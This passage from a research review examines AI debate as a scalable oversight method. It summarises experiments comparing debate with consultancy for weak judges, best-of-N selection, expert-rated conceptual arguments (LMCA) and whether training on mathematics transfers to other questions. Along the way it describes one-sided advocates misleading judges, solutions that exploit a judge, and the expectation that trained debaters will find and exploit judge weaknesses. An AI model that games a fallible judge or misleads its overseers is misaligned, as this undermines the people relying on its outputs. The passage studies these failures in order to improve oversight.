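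Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so its help could easily leave a judge worse off, and Kenton and colleagues admit that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. The table compares each judge's performance with debate to its performance when answering alone and without the article.

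| Judge | Hidden article | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The one positive result in the last column is fragile, because with four judges the simplest correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference either (p = 0.11).

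On tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Debate helped on these tasks by giving the judge some of the information it was missing, not by improving the judge's reasoning.

The same study rated debaters by persuasiveness and found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges on the tasks with a hidden article. On the tasks without one, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. Debate training is supposed to produce stronger debaters, but if a much stronger model hardly changes the verdicts on a task, a somewhat better-trained one probably won't either.

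The judges may be part of the reason. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions but not to weigh two sides of a debate. The GPT-3.5 judge that George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller trained on debates gained four points on questions with no hidden text, which supports this explanation.

An average over all questions can also hide a benefit. In a variant called open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. When that first answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often than they did with a consultant who had chosen its own answer. When it was right, they did somewhat worse. Suppose the debater is right on a share $q$ of questions, and that adding an opponent costs the judge $l$ points of accuracy on those questions and gains it $g$ points on the rest. The overall change is

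$$\Delta = (1 - q)\,g - q\,l$$

On the tasks with no article, the debater chose correctly 84 percent of the time. If the opponent lowered the judge's accuracy by one point when the debater was right, it had to raise accuracy by more than five points when the debater was wrong to keep overall accuracy from falling. On a task where the debater is right half the time, a one-point gain would be enough. So debate should help more on tasks where the debater is often wrong, even if the judge is no better at following the arguments.

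### A critic that knows better than the judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can already see everything. The paper is an extended account of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding mathematics to the code and logic tasks covered there. In debate, a proposer writes an answer, a critic explains whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The code tasks are 976 competitive programming problems. The logic tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that require inferring a rule from coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The mathematics tasks are olympiad-style problems from three collections.

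They score the judge with macro-F1. This measure first calculates a separate score for right and wrong answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where, for one kind of answer, $TP$ counts the answers the judge labels correctly, $FP$ the answers of the other kind that it mistakes for this kind, and $FN$ the answers of this kind that it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that accepts everything when 60.8 percent of the answers are right has an accuracy of 60.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

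| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
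| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate clearly beat consultancy with three of the five pairings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the split to two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

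The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether it had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 88 percent of these transcripts, in both consultancy and debate. In the two unsuccessful pairings, a second opinion apparently led the judges to check less often. The gpt-oss judge checked 82 percent of the time in consultancy but only 31 percent in debate, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 percent.

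All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but this did not predict which pairings would benefit from debate. A critic that checks better than it solves adds nothing if the judge can check equally well.

Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether one would be enough without the other. It also included only five pairings, and the successful ones used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference in results. The researchers acknowledge both problems and treat the condition as a hypothesis.

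How much debate helps on mathematics depends on what it is compared with. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate beat consultancy by 14 points on code and almost 16 on mathematics. Compared with a judge that saw only the answer, debate added 17 points on code but only 5 on mathematics. Consultancy did much worse than this answer-only judge in mathematics, apparently because a one-sided defence persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. For gpt-oss, debate's six-point advantage over consultancy in mathematics disappears when the answer-only judge is the baseline. That baseline is more useful because someone who needs a reward for training can always show the judge the answer without any defence.

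A commenter on the forum post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. If half the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random and accepts 90 percent of them scores about 0.40, while one that accepts half scores 0.50. A format could therefore raise the score just by making the judge accept fewer answers, without helping it tell right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues replied with results for balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, which is 50 percent for both of these guessers. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant in five of the eight cases, with gains of 5.8 to 14.3 points.

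The commenter also objected that this isn't adversarial debate and looks more like a grader with additional steps. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is collaborative. The critic may side with the proposer, so neither side has to defend an answer it considers wrong. This seriously limits what the results can show about whether debate still works when one side is trying to mislead the judge.

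It is also unclear how much the judge contributes. In the successful pairings, its macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so taking the critic's opinion as the verdict would have worked about as well. With the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the transcript review found almost constant checking, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably rubber-stamping, but they also note that critics tend to be wrong on the harder questions, where the judge would struggle anyway. The missing comparison is how the judge does on those same questions when it sees only the answer.

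Rebuttals added nothing measurable in the successful pairings. In the code and logic tests, the judge reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether it read the full debate or just the proposer's answer and the critic's first speech. In mathematics, the weakest judge scored 0.625 without rebuttals and 0.575 with them. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one turn and three. These debates all have fixed turns, but Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study a less structured kind in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

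Elasky and colleagues hope to use debate for tasks such as planning experiments or directing research, where a critic might point out a hidden confound, but they have not tested it on such tasks.

### Choosing the winning arguments instead of training

All these experiments use whatever arguments a model produces when prompted. A trained debater would produce winning arguments more often. Arcadia Alignment imitates this by generating many arguments and choosing among them, a method called best-of-N.

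For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker judge scores each complete exchange by the probability it gives to the solution being right. Reinforcement learning would now make the winning solutions more probable by changing the model's weights. Best-of-N makes them more probable by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ random draws. If $N$ solutions are ranked so that the worst has rank 1 and the best has rank $N$, the solution with rank $r$ is chosen with probability

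$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The best of 50 solutions has a 2 percent chance of being picked in a single draw and an 18 percent chance in ten draws, so increasing $n$, the number of draws, acts like training for longer. The critic chooses the critiques that give each solution the lowest score, and the proposer then chooses the solutions that still score highest after those critiques. The researchers can increase the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately, which is difficult in a real training run.

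The test of debate without training used 28 questions from programming (LiveCodeBench), an easier version of the ARC puzzles, and formal proofs in the language Lean. It measured proposal accuracy.

| | Programming | Grid puzzles | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting solutions, no critic | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Signs that solutions exploit the judge |
| Adding an unselected critic | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
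| Selecting the critiques too | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Adding a rebuttal | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

Most of the benefit therefore came from selecting solutions against a critic whose own critiques had not been selected. Choosing stronger critiques mattered on some individual questions but made no detectable difference on average, though the test could have missed a small one. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust the critics.

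Best-of-N chooses separately on each question, so what works on one question can't influence the next. It can show whether a debate format rewards correct answers on a given task, but not whether a skill would carry over to another task. It also can't reveal a trick that fools the judge on every question, which Arcadia Alignment expects real training might find.

### People with beliefs of their own

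Human judges have prior opinions as well as gaps in their knowledge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant. The 121 claims were controversial among the public, but scientific papers had settled them, so participants' judgements could be checked against known answers.

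Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions. Participants with mainstream views ended 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics ended 4.7 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

In the mainstream group, debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers equally often, in about 15 percent of sessions. Debate did better only because participants abandoned right answers less often, in 8.6 percent of debate sessions compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. Debate helped people resist a misleading adviser more than it helped them learn. The debaters also had reference sources to cite, so the task is more like those with a hidden article than like mathematics.

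Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and models on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them. The five experiments included 507 people, about half of whom held a false general belief about the topic.

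In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate figures match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final score is about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. Some of the gain may reflect the low starting point. But accuracy also rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in another group, which read a debate before discussing it. That rise was not significant after correction, but it makes a real effect more likely.

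Models without an assigned belief began much higher. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were significant. The title's contrast between humans and models is too simple, since one model did improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and most of these models probably knew the facts already. That doesn't explain the result for Gemma, which lacked many of the facts and still ended close to chance. It may have been too weak to follow the arguments, as Gemma 7B seems to have been in 2024.

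Giving models initial false beliefs did not make them behave like people. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13 to 8 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind for good reasons, so these results may partly measure how it handled conflicting instructions.

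Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different aspect of the topic after the debate. They scored 58.4 percent, almost the same as people asked about the claim they had seen debated. But the 95 percent interval runs from 49 to 67 percent, which includes the score expected from guessing. Even a clear result would show that facts about a topic carry over to related questions, not that anyone had become a better judge. For example, someone who learns from a debate about 1970s policy that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to answer a question about a later accident.

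### Which tasks should benefit

The best-supported predictor of whether debate helps is whether the debaters can show the judge relevant evidence it doesn't have. Conceptual questions meet this condition only in part. Debaters may know arguments or distinctions that the judge hasn't seen, but no hidden passage settles whether, say, a perfect copy of a person is the same person.

Debate also helps more when the judge can check an objection more easily than it can answer the question. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 work on mathematics, point out that debate loses some of its theoretical advantage when checking a solution requires deriving the answer independently. Objections to conceptual arguments vary in how easily a judge can check them. A judge can often see that a word has changed meaning between two premises, or that a counterexample fits a definition. It can't check in the same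 way whether an argument gives too little weight to future people, because that depends on the judgment in dispute.

For debate to help, the judge must have room to improve and be able to follow the debate. Conceptual questions probably leave plenty of room, but judges also tend to have strong opinions about them already. The COVID-19 results offer some hope that debate can protect a sound opinion from a misleading adviser, although it took an answer key to tell which opinions were sound.

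The same difficulty affects the requirement that the critic be a better classifier than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends measuring the difference between the two on the intended questions before relying on debate. Nobody can measure it directly on conceptual questions, so a researcher would have to use a substitute, such as agreement with experts, and defend that choice.

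## What has been measured on conceptual questions without answer keys

The most developed substitute for an answer key on conceptual questions is a collection of expert ratings of arguments. Other studies use AI judges' preferences, which are cheaper to collect but weaker evidence that an argument is sound.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual if it has no accessible answer or agreed method but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Free will and most of ethics qualify. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it, and neither does whether some chemical causes cancer. Many subjects mix the two kinds of question. For example, mathematics can settle whether a list of requirements for a voting system is self-contradictory,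 but which requirements the system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

Because there is no answer key, Cooper and colleagues have experts rate arguments rather than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it fails when infinite amounts of happiness are involved. If Alice has already limited her theory to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can agree on that whatever they think of utilitarianism. Cooper and colleagues add that arguments are easier to rate when the rater can see what the other side has already said.

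Each item in their dataset, later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts score the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much the position depends on the point under attack, and strength is how successful the attack is. Experts also score correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight") and keeping to a single issue, and then give an overall score. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, about half of them written by models. The subjects included decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

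Emery Cooper rated almost every critique herself, so the substitute key is largely one person's judgement. To see how far others shared it, Cooper and colleagues used a measure that combines all the scales:

$$L = 0.5\,|o-\hat o| + 0.2\,|cs-\hat c\hat s| + 0.1\,|l-\hat l| + 0.1\,|t-\hat t| + 0.05\,|w-\hat w| + 0.05\,|u-\hat u|$$

Here $o$ is the overall score, $c$ centrality, $s$ strength, $l$ clarity, $t$ correctness, $w$ dead weight and $u$ single issue. Letters with hats are the ratings under test. Centrality and strength appear only as a product because the same critique can often be read as either a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main one. If the expert found a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average on 209 critiques that both had rated. The ratings of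 GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208.

In a further test, four raters scored 52 critiques independently, and two others scored some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was. The whole approach depends on raters being able to do this. But four of the six raters created the dataset, and agreement after a long discussion among colleagues isn't independent confirmation. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more.

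### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One item is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this critique at 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only states what somebody believes. Similarly, "Tom believes the earth is flat" makes no claim about the shape of the earth. Another critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three experts rated the strength of this critique at 1.

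Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. It wrote that the premise does describe a belief, but concluded that the content of the belief introduces a hidden moral claim. This was among its largest errors, though Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. A debate judge with this weakness would be easy to exploit. The bad critique is short, clear and resembles a well-known objection, so a critic rewarded for convincing Opus 4 would learn to write similar critiques.

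### The weighted pairwise ranking error

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues mainly look at whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Take two critiques with expert overall ratings $r_i > r_j$, and let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$ be the model's ratings. The loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

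The weighted pairwise ranking error is the loss averaged over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0.95, 0.35 and 0.05. A model that swaps the best two loses 0.60 on one of the three pairs, for an error of 0.20. Swapping the worst two gives an error of only 0.10, because the experts rated them closer together.

On 856 pairs, random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-4o had an error of 0.146 and GPT-5 had 0.080, with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.016, so GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random ratings.

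A model that gives every bad critique 0.8 and every good one 0.9 gets a perfect score on this measure, but it would be useless as a debate judge that has to decide whether to accept a single objection. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score fairly well just by recognising the style, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

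### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before they answer. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, one in each pair with this mode and one without. The thinking version had a lower error in six pairs, a higher error in three, and the same error in one. No difference exceeded 0.015, while the intervals on single scores were mostly around 0.02. This surprised them because they believe longer reasoning can improve ratings. Their best guess is that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

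If their guess is right, debate training on mathematics looks less promising, but the comparison is a poor test of it. In six of the ten pairs, the two versions are the same model with thinking switched on or off. Both versions would have any general skills the model had learned from training on mathematics, so comparing them wouldn't reveal those skills. The other four pairs each compare two separate models. In three of those, the reasoning model did slightly better, again within the margin of error.

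*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's error fell by nearly a quarter with reasoning, from 0.065 to 0.050. Qwen 3.6-27B's error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two sets compare different things. In 2025, the models wrote out an analysis of each critique even with thinking switched off, as Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia. In 2026, the versions without reasoning had to give a number immediately. Writing some analysis may help even if adding long private reasoning makes little further difference. The 2026 figures also come from a small preliminary check with no error margins. They still make it hard to claim that reasoning is useless for judging conceptual arguments, at least in a strong model, but they can't show where the model learned to reason about them.

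### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged LMCA with two other benchmarks. LMCA now has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and makes up 60 percent of the index.

ACCoRD, a benchmark that tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, contributes 20 percent of the index. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked by hand. The remaining 20 percent comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Most of them are about how to act when someone can predict your choice or when you are dealing with a copy of yourself.

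Only the LMCA part compares models with expert judgements of arguments. A model with consistent but absurd opinions could get a perfect score on ACCoRD. DTBench has an answer key. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the score for random guessing on DTBench at 40 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scores 98 percent.

On the index, 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to the highest possible score. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two, that gives a ceiling of

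$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

The best model as of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate in about a year. (These scores aren't on the same scale as the ranking errors. For LMCA, according to Epoch AI, the index uses the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts'.)

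The rise does not show whether training on mathematics and code improves conceptual reasoning. Companies did a great deal of this training over the same period, but from one release to the next, a company may also change the model's size, the text and human feedback used to train it, and how long it can reason. If all of these improve together, mathematics scores and conceptual scores will rise together even if neither skill contributes to the other.

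For debate training, the published scores don't provide even a correlation. The models in the 2025 tables and in the index as published on 12 August 2026 are companies' general-purpose releases, and neither publication lists any of them as debate-trained. A company might have used debate in training one of them, but a single score per model isn't enough to identify debate's effect.

### What training on mathematics does elsewhere

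Separating these causes takes a controlled experiment in which researchers train one model only on mathematics and test it on something else. Several groups have done this, though not with conceptual questions.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. One version imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. They then tested both on other kinds of reasoning, such as science and programming, and on four "non-reasoning" tests that included conversation about a text, commonsense questions and following instructions. For each group of tests $g$, they averaged the relative gains over the starting model and divided by the same average for mathematics:

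$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Unlike the retained share, this Transferability Index divides by the gain on the training subject.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the non-reasoning tests from 45.7 to 53.2, while the two imitation-trained models fell to 21.1 and 29.0. Its index on these tests was 29, but nearly all of that came from one test. On conversation about a text, the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182 percent, while the gains on the other three tests were between 1 and 14 percent. Without the conversation test, the index falls to about 5. The original model probably scored only 10 because it often failed to give its answers in a usable form. The index can also exaggerate transfer from imitation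 training. One imitation-trained model has an index of 741 for other kinds of reasoning, mainly because it had gained little in mathematics and its score on a planning test had started very low.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less hopeful result. It compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Since those models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained one small model separately on 40,000 problems from each of three areas: mathematics, code, and a mixture of knowledge-based subjects. Gains in mathematics and code carried over to each other but not to law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based questions did help with mathematics and code. Skills therefore transferred mostly from knowledge-based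 subjects to mathematics and code, which is the opposite of what someone would need if they planned to train where answers are easy to check.

The two studies may disagree partly because they started with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues trained a raw base model, which still had to learn how to present an answer. *Breaking Barriers* started with models that could already follow instructions, so they had less of this easy improvement left to make. Both studies tested models on questions with answer keys, even in the "non-reasoning" group. Their results are evidence about whether skills carry over to new subjects, but conceptual questions differ in also having no answer key.

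Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Where and What to Reward?* by testing on open-ended requests. They varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. The questions were competition mathematics, mixed subjects (mostly science) or ordinary chat. The reward came either from an automatic check against the answer key or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole answer without seeing any key. Each run used about 5,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of the time that an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's. The last column gives the retained share for training on mathematics with the key, counting chat training as training on the test task itself.

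| Starting model and test | Untrained | Mathematics, key | Mathematics, reward model | Chat, reward model | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 85.1 | 59% |

Training on mathematics alone therefore produced roughly half, or somewhat more, of the gain in chat that came from training on chat. These were again base models, so much of that half may simply come from learning to answer properly. The gain from chat training may also be overstated, because a reward model and an AI judge are likely to favour similar answers. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the smaller chat-trained model still scored higher on AlpacaEval (21.9) than the mathematics-trained one (8.9).

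The column for mathematics with a reward model is the most relevant to debate, because the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues and of Wells and colleagues also used mathematics questions with a reward from a fallible judge. In Yin and colleagues' experiment with the smaller model, replacing the answer key with a reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the questions were mathematics, but 12.7 points when they covered mixed subjects. They conclude that the choice of reward matters mainly when answers can differ in more than the final result. Unlike a debate judge, a reward model doesn't receive an opponent's arguments. But if the same holds for debate, switching from a key to a judge while still training on mathematics would do little to improve open-ended work. The self-debate models' lack of improvement in summarising news is consistent with this.

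In the reverse direction, training on chat without answer keys improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. The chat-trained model scored 79.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems, against 79.8 for the model trained on mathematics and 71.6 for the untrained one. An analysis of its mistakes showed fewer reasoning errors, so tidier formatting doesn't explain the gain. It seems that short training runs like these mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and that many kinds of training can do this. A gain on conceptual questions after debate training on mathematics might therefore have little to do with debate.

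Being good at chat is also very different from being able to judge or construct a sound argument. An AI judge may prefer one reply to another because of its tone or thoroughness. In the Aunt Dahlia case, a strong model had already judged the first critique favorably.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

Researchers can also skip the transfer problem and train directly on conceptual questions, with the expert ratings as a key. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a first attempt with Qwen 3.6-27B. The model reads a position and a critique and gives a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ it gives each one:

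$$\hat r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

Training only on this average would let the model produce a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The researchers instead trained it to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so that near misses were penalised only slightly. This method needs only ratings, and experts find it far easier to rate a critique than to write out reasoning about it for the model to imitate.

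The trained judge beat the original on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. On average it closed about half of the gap between the original and Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both of those models reasoned at length before answering.

On one of the five splits, longer training reduced the error further. The error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after the usual three passes through the data, and 0.053 after twelve. The twelve-pass run used only 262 critiques because the researchers had set aside a quarter of the training positions. If Opus 4.8's error on that split was near the 0.050 of the preliminary check, the trained model had nearly matched it. This is only one split, but it suggests that the model already had most of the necessary ability and needed fairly few examples to learn what the experts were looking for.

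The judge improved mostly on weak critiques. On one test set, 58 model-written critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The untrained judge gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29 percent of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10 percent of 42 equally weak critiques written by people. After training, it rated none of the weak critiques that high. This improvement is useful for a debate judge, which would mostly have to resist fluent but bad arguments by models. It is partly due to how the dataset was built, since its creators deliberately included model-written critiques that earlier AI judges disagreed about or rated too highly.

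To check whether the judge had only learned to distrust the way models write, the researchers had the critiques rewritten and also translated into Mandarin. The improvement persisted on the rewrites. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five splits, but with twelve passes on the one split its error fell from 0.098 to 0.055, almost as low as in English. So the judge doesn't depend on particular wordings, but it might still depend on something largely unchanged by rewriting and translation, such as length, since the long critiques in LMCA tend to be the good ones. A test on critiques matched for length would help to rule that out.

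These tests show transfer across wording and language, but not from questions with an answer key to conceptual ones, because the judge was trained on conceptual arguments. The test critiques came from the same collection, with the same rubric and mostly the same rater. That makes this test the conceptual counterpart of the new-question tests that Singh and colleagues ran on judges of mathematics. Testing transfer from answer-key questions to conceptual ones would require training a judge on debates about mathematics or reading comprehension, then measuring its ranking error on LMCA before it had seen any expert ratings. The judge trained on those ratings would provide the denominator for calculating the share retained.

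The researchers want to use such judges as a reward for training other models, and they expect those models to find and exploit many weaknesses in the judges. The published results don't test this, because the weak critiques came from models that weren't trying to fool this particular judge, whereas a debater in training would be.

### Dialogue about carbon markets

In Bailey (2025), *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, models practised discussing questions that have no answer key. Seven agents with different outlooks, including an economist, an environmental scientist and an indigenous rights advocate, discussed nine questions about the governance of carbon markets for five rounds each. The underlying models' weights stayed fixed. After each round, each agent wrote down what had worked and what it had missed. In some versions, it could then revise parts of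 its own instructions, such as its priorities and style of argument.

The agents started with different views but were not told to win, and no judge rewarded them during the discussions. Bailey considers this an advantage because it gives the agents no reason to bluff. It also makes the experiment closer to cooperative debate than to adversarial debate.

Afterwards, the agents answered a fixed set of questions on climate policy and related subjects. GPT-4.1 compared the answers two at a time, always from agents with the same persona. The table gives Elo ratings, which can be compared within a column but not between columns.

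| Version | Qwen3-30B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of the discussions | 1143 | 1094 |
| Memory | 1136 | 1170 |
| Memory and web search | 1110 | 1204 |
| Memory and revised instructions | 1294 | 1234 |
| Memory, revised instructions and web search | 1316 | 1278 |

The 158-point gap between the second and fourth versions of Qwen means that the higher-rated one wins about 71 percent of comparisons. For o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the equivalent gap is 64 points, or 59 percent. Remembering the discussions did not improve Qwen by itself, so its improvement depended on rewriting the instructions. It is unclear whether the discussions were also necessary, because no version reflected and revised its instructions without talking to anyone. When Bailey ran agents from both models in a single tournament, the best Qwen agents still rated 59 points below the o4-mini agents that had no memory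 of any discussion.

The judging is the weakest part. GPT-4.1 was told to prefer the answer that looked more like the work of a sophisticated, experienced expert, and to credit depth, evidence, strategy and attention to those affected. An agent that had picked up the field's vocabulary over 45 rounds would do well on that even if its reasoning hadn't improved. Human judges reviewed a random fifth of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4.1 80 percent of the time, which is respectable, but vocabulary can impress people too. All the test questions were also close to the subject of the discussions, so the results can't show whether an agent that had argued about carbon markets would be any better at a topic like the ethics of voting. A more convincing test would have experts rate individual arguments from the two kinds of agent, as was done for LMCA.

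## Arguments about carrying debate skills to questions without answers

Nobody seems to have trained a debater on mathematics or reading comprehension and then had experts rate its arguments on conceptual questions. Claims about whether such a debater's skills would carry over therefore still rest mostly on reasoning, although evidence supports some of the premises.

### Habits that work on any subject

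The simplest case for transfer goes like this:

1. To win debates, a model has to support its claims, find the weakest step in its opponent's argument and answer objections.
2. These habits improve reasoning on almost any subject.
3. A model that learns them on one subject will use them on others.
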